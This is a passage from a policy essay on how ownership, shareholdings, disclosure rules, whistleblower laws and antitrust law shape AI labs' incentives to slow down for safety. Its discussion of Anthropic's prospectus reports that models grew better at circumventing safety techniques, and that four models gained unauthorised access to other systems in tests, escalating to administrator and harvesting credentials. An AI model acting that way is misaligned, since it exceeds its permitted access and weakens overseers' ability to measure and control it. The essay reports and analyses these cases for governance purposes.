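where n is the number of teams and μ is the range of capabilities. If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. A small μ means that teams differ little in skill, so cutting corners is more likely to decide the race.

Shareholdings change the model's enmity value, e. If two companies each own 40% of the other and their managers maximise their own company's value, the managers value the other company's success 40% as much as their own, so e is 0.6. The next table applies this to two teams with μ set at 0.5. The original model does not include shareholdings, and the percentages are illustrations of how it works, not forecasts.

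| Stake each company owns in the other | Chance of disaster if nobody knows the teams' capabilities | Chance of disaster if everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 83% |
| 5% | 74% | 82% |
| 40% | 58% | 72% |
| 60% | 38% | 59% |
| 75% | 0% | 42% |

Stakes of the size that Japanese companies typically held barely change the risk, while very large ones reduce it substantially. The risk is higher in the last column because two teams that know they are close have more reason to cut corners. Companies that own part of each other usually learn more about each other, which can offset some of the benefit of cross-shareholdings. If 40% stakes also led two secretive labs to reveal their capabilities, the risk would fall only from 75% to 72%.

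More teams also make the race more dangerous. With five unconnected teams and no information, the chance of disaster in this example rises from 75% to 90%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. Noetra's 44 investors have done something similar by backing one developer, although few of them would have built a frontier model alone.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas labs release new AI models every few months and share the market. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, so it leaves out harm to strangers. Teams with no enmity toward each other would be careful in the model because they would lose everything in a disaster. But in the delay rule, decision-makers bear only 20% of the harm, so they may release too early even without a rival they dislike.

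### An owner with a share of the rival

In the original delay rule, waiting costs the lab a lead worth $1 billion and saves its decision-makers $0.5 billion in expected harm. Suppose the lab's owner also holds part of the rival that takes the lead. The cost becomes

**value of the lead × (1 − owner's stake in the rival)**

With a 40% stake in the rival, the owner gets back $0.4 billion, so waiting costs $0.6 billion and the lab still releases the model. With a 60% stake, waiting costs $0.4 billion and the lab delays. The break-even point is 50%, and competition authorities would probably treat a stake of that size as a merger.

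This assumes that the rival gains everything the lab loses. If it gained only 70% of the lead's value and the rest went to other developers, a 60% stake would return $0.42 billion. Waiting would then cost $0.58 billion, so the lab would release.

It also assumes that an accident at the lab would not benefit the rival. The owner's share of the $500 billion in harm is $100 billion. If $40 billion of that is business that would move to the rival after an accident, an owner with 60% of the rival would get $24 billion back. The delay would then save only $0.38 billion, slightly less than the $0.4 billion it costs. If the accident instead frightened customers away from AI, the rival would lose business too, and the owner would have more reason to wait.

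The discussion so far has assumed an owner who holds the whole lab. If a delay moved $100 million from an investor's 10% stake in the lab to the same investor's 10% stake in its rival, it would cost the investor nothing. Small stakes can therefore change what an investor wants if they are about equal, but an investor with 10% rarely decides when a lab releases a model.

### Do shared owners reduce competition?

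Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018), the best-known study, examined American airlines, most of which have large asset managers among their shareholders. It found that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners.

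Other economists dispute this. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and concluded that the result came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies taking their shareholders' other investments into account.

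Critics also ask how a fund that owns 6% of an airline would get the airline's managers to compete less. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz suggest that the fund needn't tell them to. They found that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance where rivals have more owners in common, which gives managers less reason to compete for customers. A lab could reduce its managers' incentive to compete in a similar way, whoever owned it, by not linking their pay to market share.

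Research on drug companies addresses the question of delay more directly. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor (2023) found that venture capitalists who had invested in competing drug start-ups tended to hold back projects at the start-up that was behind, apparently to avoid paying twice for the same discovery. An investor in two AI labs might likewise slow the weaker one and leave the leader alone. That could still make the leader safer. In the version of the race model where capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on how far it is ahead of the runner-up, because a larger lead gives it more time to be careful.

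### How today's AI companies are connected

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its listing and a private share sale had closed. The seven buyers in the private sale were Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC. According to Zinner, five of them already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing, directly or through partners. The table shows the most important links between suppliers and labs.

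| Company | Shares in labs | What it supplies | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | Computing for Anthropic and OpenAI | Nova |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | Chips and computing for Anthropic | Gemini |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and a much smaller part of Anthropic | Computing for both | MAI |
| Nvidia | Parts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral | Chips for most labs | Nemotron |
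| Broadcom | About $1 billion of Anthropic | Chips for Anthropic, and loans to pay the rent on them | None |
| SpaceX | None reported in Anthropic | Computing for Anthropic | Grok |

In its final prospectus, Anthropic describes three of these companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" all at once (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

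The arrangement only partly resembles a keiretsu. In Toyota's group, a large manufacturer supports smaller suppliers, but here giant suppliers finance their customer. The shareholdings also run in one direction. Google profits when Anthropic does well, but Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so it gains nothing when Gemini takes its customers.

A stake in a rival can make a company compete less aggressively, even if it gives the company no influence over the rival. Suppose Google considered delaying Gemini by a month, which would hand Anthropic the whole of a lead worth $1 billion. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would return $134 million, reducing the cost of the delay to $866 million. That is still well above the $0.5 billion Google would save by delaying, so it would release Gemini on schedule.

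Unequal stakes can also make an investor want caution at one lab and speed at another. If Anthropic delayed and OpenAI took the lead, Microsoft would gain $270 million from its 27% stake in OpenAI, so it would have a financial reason to welcome the delay. If OpenAI delayed, Microsoft would lose $270 million and avoid $135 million in expected harm. It would need a 13.5% stake in Anthropic to break even, far more than it appears to own.

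The links also spread information, which is a danger in the race model. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue from customers who bought Claude through a cloud provider. Lichtenberg reports that these providers can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms on their platforms. The prospectus warns that the providers might learn things that help their own competing products.

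### Why a supplier might want more speed

Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, or about $1.4 billion a month, "regardless of actual usage". It owes Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years on similar terms. Anthropic can leave either contract early only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). A month's delay would therefore cost these suppliers little of this guaranteed money. But they also want sales above the minimum and another large contract afterwards, and both depend on how fast Anthropic grows.

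How much a supplier cares about those sales depends on what else it owns. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice the minimum it will receive for ten years of computing, so Amazon probably thinks more like an owner. Akamai, which runs a network of data centres, has more reason to think like a seller, because a contract with Anthropic is worth 39% of its revenue each year.

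Amazon has also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which would be roughly 6% of the company at its valuation at the time. The next table combines that 6% with the numbers from the delay rule.

| Effect on Amazon | Anthropic delays alone and OpenAI takes the lead | Both labs delay by a month |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lead, through Anthropic | −$146 million | 0 |
| Value of the lead, through OpenAI | +$60 million | 0 |
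| Expected harm avoided | +$73 million | +$103 million |
| Total as an owner | −$13 million | +$103 million |

As an owner, Amazon would be almost indifferent to a delay at Anthropic alone and would gain if both Anthropic and OpenAI waited. As a supplier, it might oppose a joint delay. If Anthropic waited alone, many of its customers would go to OpenAI, which also rents computers from Amazon. If both labs waited, customers would have no new model to use, and Amazon would lose the extra computing sales at both. It would oppose the joint delay if this reduced its profit by more than $103 million. Owning shares in several labs makes an investor care less about which one wins, but selling computing to all of them gives it more reason to want the whole industry to move quickly.

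Companies that sell computing depend heavily on their two largest customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, counts $730 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic, including amounts that are only upper limits. Oracle's roughly $300 billion comes entirely from OpenAI. A supplier that has borrowed to build data centres for one lab can't easily wait while that lab slows down.

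Some suppliers' financing also depends on growth. Google can defer part of the money it has promised if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's further $15 billion arrives in stages as more computing capacity comes into use. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for its chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

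None of this puts much pressure on Anthropic while it has the money from its listing, and it has exceeded Google's revenue targets so far. But its costs can rise quickly, as *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) shows. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. In a long downturn, a delay that reduced revenue could also hold up the next payment from a supplier, just when Anthropic needed it.

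### What nonvoting shares prevent

Amazon, Google and the other suppliers hold nonvoting Class N shares in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry the same financial rights as ordinary shares and generally turn into voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer.

Google therefore can't use its stake to vote for directors who would slow Anthropic down for Gemini's benefit, and Amazon can't vote for directors who would speed it up to sell more computing. Even if they could, the founders' special share would defeat them for now. If that share lapsed, this restriction would keep Amazon and Google from having the two largest blocks of votes for three of the seven board seats.

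The restriction also blocks the benefit that shared owners might bring. An investor with equal stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI might want both to be more careful, but it could not vote for that at Anthropic. Giving suppliers voting rights would be a poor remedy, because they sell computing to the companies they invest in and many build competing models. Pension funds and index funds that own shares in several developers would have fewer conflicts of interest. They can buy Anthropic's voting shares, but the founders can outvote them.

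Contracts give suppliers other kinds of influence. SpaceX expects up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic for computing, and payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. From early 2027, either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then withdraw computers that a competitor depends on, but it would lose a major customer. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's payments amount to 63% of SpaceX's revenue. Zinner notes that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. If SpaceX did withdraw its computers, Anthropic might have to postpone a model, but it would also have less computing power for safety tests.

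## Would such a lab disclose more about its risks, or less?

A lab with German or Japanese institutions would probably tell its bank, partners and employee directors more about its risks, and the public less. Research on company accounts suggests the same, although companies in Sweden and Norway, where employees also sit on boards, report about as openly as British ones. There is almost no evidence from AI developers, because neither of the best-known rankings of their openness included a company from a coordinated economy in December 2025.

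### Why a lab might keep its risks private

People want to know about a company before they lend it money or buy its shares. A company with thousands of small investors has to publish what they need to know, but one with a few large backers can tell them in private.

Suppose a lab wants to borrow $10 billion but has not shown anyone its safety test results. Lenders fear the worst and charge it two percentage points more in interest, or $200 million a year. Publishing the results would remove that extra charge but cost the lab $120 million a year in lost customers, so a lab that borrows from the public gains $80 million a year by publishing. A lab with a main bank can show the results to the bank alone and save the whole $200 million, so it has no financial reason to publish.

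The accounting study *The effect of international institutional factors on properties of accounting earnings* (Ball, Kothari and Robin, 2000) argues that American and British companies inform their investors mainly through public disclosure, while German and Japanese companies inform banks, employees and other insiders privately. In Germany and Japan, reported profit also has more influence on dividends, bonuses and taxes. Those who receive these payments prefer steady profits, which gives managers a reason to smooth out bad years.

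### What company accounts show

Ball and colleagues tested this with about 40,000 annual company results from 1985 to 1995. They compared four countries with English-style common law (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) with three that rely on legal codes (France, Germany and Japan). They used the change in a company's market value as a measure of the year's good or bad news, then checked how much of that news appeared in the same year's profits. Profits reflected news sooner in the common-law countries, especially bad news.

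Leuz, Nanda and Wysocki (2003), in *Earnings management and investor protection*, looked for signs that managers had adjusted their profits to hide how the business was doing. They studied 8,616 companies in 31 countries between 1990 and 1999, using four measures:

- how much steadier a company's profits were than its cash flow
- how closely its accounting adjustments offset changes in cash flow
- how large those adjustments were
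- how many companies in a country reported a small profit for each one that reported a small loss

The last measure works because a manager can often turn a small loss into a small profit, but can't hide a large loss so easily. Each country's overall score is its average rank on the four measures, and a higher score means more manipulation.

| Country | Overall score | Small profits for each small loss |
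|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Norway | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Sweden | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Britain | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Japan | 20.5 | 4.0 |
| Germany | 21.5 | 3.0 |
| Austria | 28.3 | 3.6 |

The scores average 4.8 for the countries Hall and Soskice call liberal (excluding New Zealand, which had too little data) and 16.9 for the ten they call coordinated.

But the coordinated economies differ widely. Norway and Sweden score slightly better than Britain, and Sweden had the highest score on a separate index of what companies included in their 1990 annual reports. Employee directors are common in Norway and Sweden, so they evidently don't prevent a company from publishing reliable accounts. Concentrated ownership and weak rights for small shareholders are more likely causes of unreliable accounts.

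Leuz and colleagues also explain the pattern differently from Ball and colleagues. They think managers and controlling owners hide a company's performance to keep benefits for themselves, such as perks or deals with their own businesses. In Ball and colleagues' explanation, the bank and the employee directors know the truth even when the public doesn't, but if Leuz and colleagues are right, managers may be deceiving some of those insiders too.

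The data are old, and listed companies in the European Union have had to use international accounting standards since 2005. American companies also have other ways to look good, such as persuading analysts to lower their forecasts and then beating them. Strict law alone may not be enough. Francis and Wang (2008) found that stronger investor protection went with better accounts only at companies audited by one of the four largest accounting firms, which have more reason to enforce the rules. AI safety has no auditors as established as these firms.

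These studies are weaker evidence about safety disclosure than about financial disclosure. A company that hides a loss will eventually run short of cash, but a lab that hides a worrying test result may never have an accident. Investors also have a direct interest in accurate profit figures, and less reason to ask about harm to strangers.

### What German board members must keep secret

German law requires all supervisory board members, whether they represent employees or shareholders, to keep confidential reports and discussions secret. A member who reveals a company secret can be held liable for damages and imprisoned for up to a year, or two years if the company is listed on a stock exchange. Prosecutors act only if the company asks them to.

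At a German lab, information about risks can pass from the staff to the board more easily than from the board to the staff. If an employee director learned that management planned to skip a safety test, the director could raise it with the rest of the board, but generally couldn't tell the works council, the union or the researchers who voted for them. Works council members also have to keep trade secrets, but may share them with employee directors.

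The confidentiality duty covers only information that the company has a real interest in keeping secret, and neither the board nor the company's articles can extend it to everything. But a member who speaks out risks a court disagreeing about what was secret. Board members sent by a public authority may report to that authority, so a state that owned part of a lab could learn more than the lab's own staff.

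American directors have to keep company secrets too. But German employees who elect a director might expect to hear about a danger, and German law largely prevents the director from telling them.

### How Olympus hid its losses

Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and medical equipment, concealed investment losses for more than a decade. It had speculated in financial markets in the 1980s and lost heavily when Japanese share prices fell. In the late 1990s, when accounting rules were about to require companies to report such investments at market value, it moved the losses to funds outside its accounts.

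Olympus eventually had to pay off the funds, so it overpaid for other companies and passed the extra money to the funds. In 2008 it bought the British company Gyrus for about $2 billion and paid advisers $687 million, roughly a third of the price, when a normal fee would have been 1% or 2%. It also paid more than $700 million for three small Japanese companies and soon wrote off most of their value.

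Olympus had a main bank, Sumitomo Mitsui, and a board made up mostly of people who had spent their careers at the company. The bank apparently never noticed. When Olympus's auditor, KPMG, questioned the acquisitions in 2009, Olympus switched to another firm.

A small Japanese magazine, *Facta*, published an insider's information about the scheme in July 2011. Olympus's recently appointed British president, Michael Woodford, read the articles in translation and began asking questions. He commissioned an outside review of the Gyrus deal and asked the chairman to resign. The board dismissed Woodford on 14 October, and he took his documents to the *Financial Times* and to British fraud investigators. Olympus admitted the scheme on 8 November, after its share price had collapsed and foreign shareholders had demanded an explanation.

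Japanese institutions mostly stayed quiet. Woodford tried to return as president but gave up in January 2012, saying the large Japanese shareholders would not support him. Olympus then chose a former Sumitomo Mitsui executive as its next chairman.

Olympus undermines the claim that insiders will know what the public doesn't. If a bank can miss more than $1 billion in losses, it could easily miss a failed test for dangerous capabilities, which it is much less qualified to understand. Olympus alone can't show that insider systems hide more, however. Tokyo Electric Power and Volkswagen also concealed serious problems, but Enron hid its debts in the United States until 2001, despite a large stock market and strict disclosure rules.

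### What the stock market made Anthropic publish

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to its business. Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words on these risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's 2012 prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that a listing will make much more information public, partly because companies want investors to trust them.

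Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The models now write much of its code and do some of its safety research, and Anthropic acknowledged that a misbehaving model could undermine that work. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

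Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed settings. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Readers learn more from an account of an actual incident like this than from a general warning.

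On safety spending, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes only the principle that frontier AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment". American accounting rules require a company to report what it spends on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety. A stock market listing therefore doesn't let outsiders check whether a lab has cut its safety budget.

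### Why risk warnings reveal less than they seem to

Shareholders can sue if a company leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have reason to include everything. A lab with excellent safeguards and a lab with poor ones may publish nearly the same warnings, and readers can't tell the labs apart. The warnings also rarely include a probability. A warning that AI "could pose" a risk would be just as accurate if the chance were one in a million as if it were between 10% and 25%, the range Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given for the chance that AI destroys humanity, according to Nolan.

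Companies may also say too little about what they would do to prevent harm. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason not to say that it might give up a great deal of profit.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions that people might lose their skills. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would describe, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Public benefit corporations already have to report periodically on how they serve the people they affect, but he finds that Anthropic's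 disclosures describe effort more than results.

The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage openness. As Chakravorti points out, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that opponents in court could use its own comments on the dangers of AI against it. A lab that publishes a detailed account of a near miss gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger. German and Japanese companies face fewer lawsuits of this kind, so they might speak more freely, but they would also lose less by keeping quiet.

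American courts punish some misleading warnings to investors. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. It kept this secret for about seven months, while its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because it can be misleading to describe a harm as merely possible after it has happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. But shareholders usually need a fall in the share price to prove a loss, so the law gives a lab little reason to reveal a danger that investors would ignore.

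These duties depend more on whether a company is listed than on where it is based. A company listed in Frankfurt or Tokyo must also publish news that would move its share price. A lab owned by a foundation, or by 44 companies as Noetra is, could avoid most of these duties by never selling shares to the public.

### How open are today's developers?

Two rankings from December 2025 compare AI developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, on topics such as training data, risks and use. The AI Safety Index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, and uses a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices, including what they publish.

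The table also shows when each company first published a safety framework and whether it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Developer | Home and control | Safety framework | EU code | Transparency (out of 100) | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US, founders and trust | 2023 | Signed | 46 | C+ |
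| OpenAI | US, foundation | 2023 | Signed | 35 | C+ |
| Google | US, founders | 2024 | Signed | 41 | C |
| Meta | US, founder | 2025 | Refused | 31 | D |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | US, founder | 2025 | Safety chapter only | 14 | D |
| Mistral | France, mixed | None by December 2025 | Signed | 18 | Not graded |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany, mostly industrial backers | None by December 2025 | Signed | Not scored | Not graded |
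| DeepSeek | China, founder | None by December 2025 | Not signed | 32 | D |

The two companies with a separate body to protect their mission, Anthropic and OpenAI, have the best safety grades. That fits the idea that ownership matters, but both were founded by people who were already worried about AI safety. That concern may have led to both the unusual ownership and the greater openness.

Transparency scores also vary widely among the American companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI scored 14. IBM is a listed company with no controlling owner, and it isn't at the frontier. The gap between these two American companies is more informative than any difference between national averages could be.

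Aleph Alpha is the only German developer that the Transparency Index has scored. In the May 2024 edition it received 75 points, joint second among 14 companies and well ahead of OpenAI's 49. Mistral's score fell from 55 in that edition to 18 in 2025, but the researchers changed the questions in between, so the drop doesn't mean that Mistral disclosed two-thirds less.

Aleph Alpha's score could reflect German habits or its customers. Like IBM, it sold to companies and government offices that want documentation. It was also well behind the frontier, so a rival had little to gain from reading about its methods.

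A developer's size and distance from the frontier can raise or lower how much it discloses, which can distort the comparison. A large developer can afford staff to write reports and answer questionnaires. A developer behind the frontier has fewer dangerous capabilities to report, so it might publish no safety framework because it thinks it doesn't need one. Noetra's launch announcement had no framework, but Noetra didn't have a model yet.

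Legal requirements make it even harder to see how ownership affects disclosure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. A framework that a large lab publishes now is therefore weak evidence about the influence of its owners or board. Frameworks from before 2026 are better evidence because labs chose to write them, though some had promised governments that they would.

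Governments are also creating their own private channels for disclosure. Companies that sign the EU code send their full framework and a report on each of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps reduce risk. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

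China's rules work similarly. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers of public AI services must register their models with regulators and pass a safety assessment before release. In 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, promised to test their models for safety. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. A regulator that receives such results can act on them, but independent researchers can't check whether the tests were any good.

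### Who can report a danger?

If a lab doesn't disclose its risks, the public may have to learn about them from its employees. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the stock market regulator 7%.

California's rules protecting AI company employees who report a danger took effect in January 2026. The EU's whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August, and Japan's stricter law on retaliation against whistleblowers took effect on 1 December.

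| | European Union | Japan | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members | Employees, recent leavers, company officers and freelancers | Employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks |
| What they can report | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Crimes and other punishable breaches of about 500 laws | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
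| Who may receive the report | The company or a public authority, including the AI Office | The company or the responsible ministry or agency | A manager, a colleague with power to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority |
| Is going to the press protected? | Only in some cases, such as imminent danger or an authority's failure to act | Only in some cases, such as imminent danger to life or a company's failure to investigate | No |

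Suppose a safety researcher finds that a lab released a model without running a test it had promised in its framework. In California the researcher could tell the attorney general, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. In Germany the researcher could tell the AI Office, and if the company then dismissed them, it would have to prove it had another reason. In Japan the researcher might have no protection. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties, so breaking a framework isn't a reportable offence unless it also breaks another law.

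Of the three laws, only California's covers reports of a danger that breaks no rule. But it protects a narrow group, and a sales manager who overheard the same news would have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports and to share those reports with their directors at least every quarter. An American lab's board should therefore hear some of what an employee director might tell a German board.

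EU whistleblower protection covers board members, which matters for codetermination. A German employee director who can't warn colleagues about a skipped test can still report it to the AI Office if skipping it breaks the AI Act, and the law lets them reveal company secrets where the report requires it.

Japan's new penalties respond to cases such as one at Olympus itself. In 2007 an employee, Masaharu Hamada, used the company's internal hotline to report that managers were trying to hire staff away from a supplier. The compliance office revealed his name to the managers, and Olympus moved him to a job he had no experience in. He won in court in 2011, and Olympus appealed until it lost in 2012. Under the new law, courts presume that a dismissal or disciplinary measure within a year of a report is retaliation, and managers responsible for one can go to prison for up to six months. That presumption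 does not cover a transfer like Hamada's.

Legal protection may also matter less in a close group of companies. Many of Noetra's engineers are on loan from its shareholders, so an engineer who reported Noetra might later return to an employer that had lost money because of the report. An American researcher who loses a job can usually find another at a rival lab but may forfeit unvested shares.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects if these exceed $1 million. Germany and Japan have no such incentive. An American employee who proved that a lab had lied to investors about its safety tests could become rich. But the reward is only for reporting breaches of securities law, and a lab that has honestly warned investors its models may be dangerous doesn't break that law by releasing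 one.

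## Could rival labs agree to slow down?

German and Japanese labs would be no freer than American ones to agree to slow down. Japan and Germany once exempted struggling industries from competition law so that they could restrict output together, but both have abolished those exemptions. EU law might still allow a narrow agreement in which labs hold back models that fail a shared safety test. American law is less predictable, and labs that misjudge it can owe three times the damage they caused.

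### What business associations do

In a coordinated economy, associations settle many questions that American companies leave to the market. In Germany, companies, researchers and public bodies write technical standards together through DIN, which the government has recognised as the national standards body since 1975. Trade associations such as VDMA, which represents machine builders, collect figures from members and publish the totals, so a company can compare itself with its industry without seeing a rival's orders.

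American labs also have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. A German lab would probably find such cooperation more familiar, but it would not be new to the industry.

Regular meetings between rivals can also hold safety back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The three had the technology to remove more pollution than the law required, but assured one another that they would not compete to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. American carmakers faced a similar accusation in 1969, so the danger isn't limited to Germany. If labs agreed on a shared test, they might likewise treat passing it as enough.

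### Japan's recession cartels

Japan banned cartels in 1947, under the American occupation. A 1953 amendment let companies form a recession cartel if the Japan Fair Trade Commission approved it. Prices had to be below the average cost of production, much of the industry had to be in danger of closing, and companies had to be unable to solve the problem by cutting costs individually. Members could then limit their output or capacity, and in some cases fix prices.

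Japan had more than 1,000 legal cartels in the mid-1960s, though most were for small businesses or exporters. Shipbuilders formed a recession cartel in 1979, after tanker orders collapsed, and cut output to about 40% of its earlier peak. Such agreements gave companies time to close shipyards and factories gradually, but they may have done little to support prices. The economist David Weinstein studied recession cartels and informal government guidance from 1957 to 1988 and found only weak effects.

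When a cartel did raise prices, customers paid more. Efficient companies also lost sales they could have won. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal refused a limit on steel output set by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), and the ministry threatened to restrict its coking coal imports until it gave in. The economist Kozo Yamamura argued that the system also encouraged overcapacity, because companies with more capacity could expect a larger quota in the next slump. Labs might likewise build up too much computing power if they expected a future agreement to divide it according to what each already had.

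A ministry's encouragement did not make an agreement legal. In 1980 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the oil industry's production limits were illegal despite MITI's involvement, but it acquitted the industry's association because the association had believed the limits were lawful.

The exemptions lost support as Japan grew richer. Critics blamed them for high prices and for protecting inefficient companies, and the United States complained that weak competition enforcement kept foreign goods out. Japan abolished recession cartels in 1999, after they had fallen out of use.

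### Germany's crisis cartels

Germany's 1957 competition act banned cartels but let the Federal Cartel Office approve some kinds, including crisis cartels for industries with lasting overcapacity. The office approved very few. In 1983 it allowed makers of welded steel mesh, which strengthens concrete, to reduce their capacity together.

Foreign producers were not part of that plan and could have taken the business the Germans gave up. Some German companies therefore made secret agreements with French and Benelux producers to limit imports. The European Commission fined 14 producers in 1989 for these and other agreements. German builders had faced higher prices and less choice under the arrangement. In 2005 Germany replaced most of its own exemptions with the EU's rules.

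### Why a promise to wait is hard to keep

In the earlier example, a lab that waited a month alone lost a lead worth $1 billion and saved its decision-makers $0.5 billion in expected harm. Suppose two labs waiting together would each lose only $0.1 billion in sales. The table shows what one lab gains or loses, compared with both labs releasing on schedule.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
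| Lab waits | +$0.4 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Lab releases | +$1 billion | 0 |

Both labs do better if both wait than if both release. But whatever its rival does, each lab gains more by releasing, so an informal promise to wait would probably fail. A penalty of more than $0.6 billion for breaking the promise would make waiting the better choice. The labs would also need a way to check on each other.

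The best-known plan for rival labs to slow down together is *Coordinated pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Developers would resume work once the danger had been investigated and reduced to an agreed level.

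*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares the legal risk of different ways to pause. A lab that decides for itself when to pause runs little risk, because American antitrust law punishes agreements between rivals. A formal contract between labs is the riskiest option. It is easier to defend separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. The penalties, notices and inspections that make a pause credible are also good evidence that the labs have an agreement.

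### How American law treats a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and limits on output, without considering the reasons for them. An agreement between rival labs to pause could count as a limit on output.

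Even if a court weighs the benefits of an agreement, it may not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead suggests that judges might treat AI differently because a disaster would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. Still, a lab's lawyers have good reason to advise against an agreement that could test this in court.

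American law lets competitors seek official support for an agreement. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it plans to challenge a proposed agreement, although this doesn't stop private lawsuits. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. It did so in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies, but a similar agreement on AI would need the administration's support.

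### The waiver request and the lawsuit

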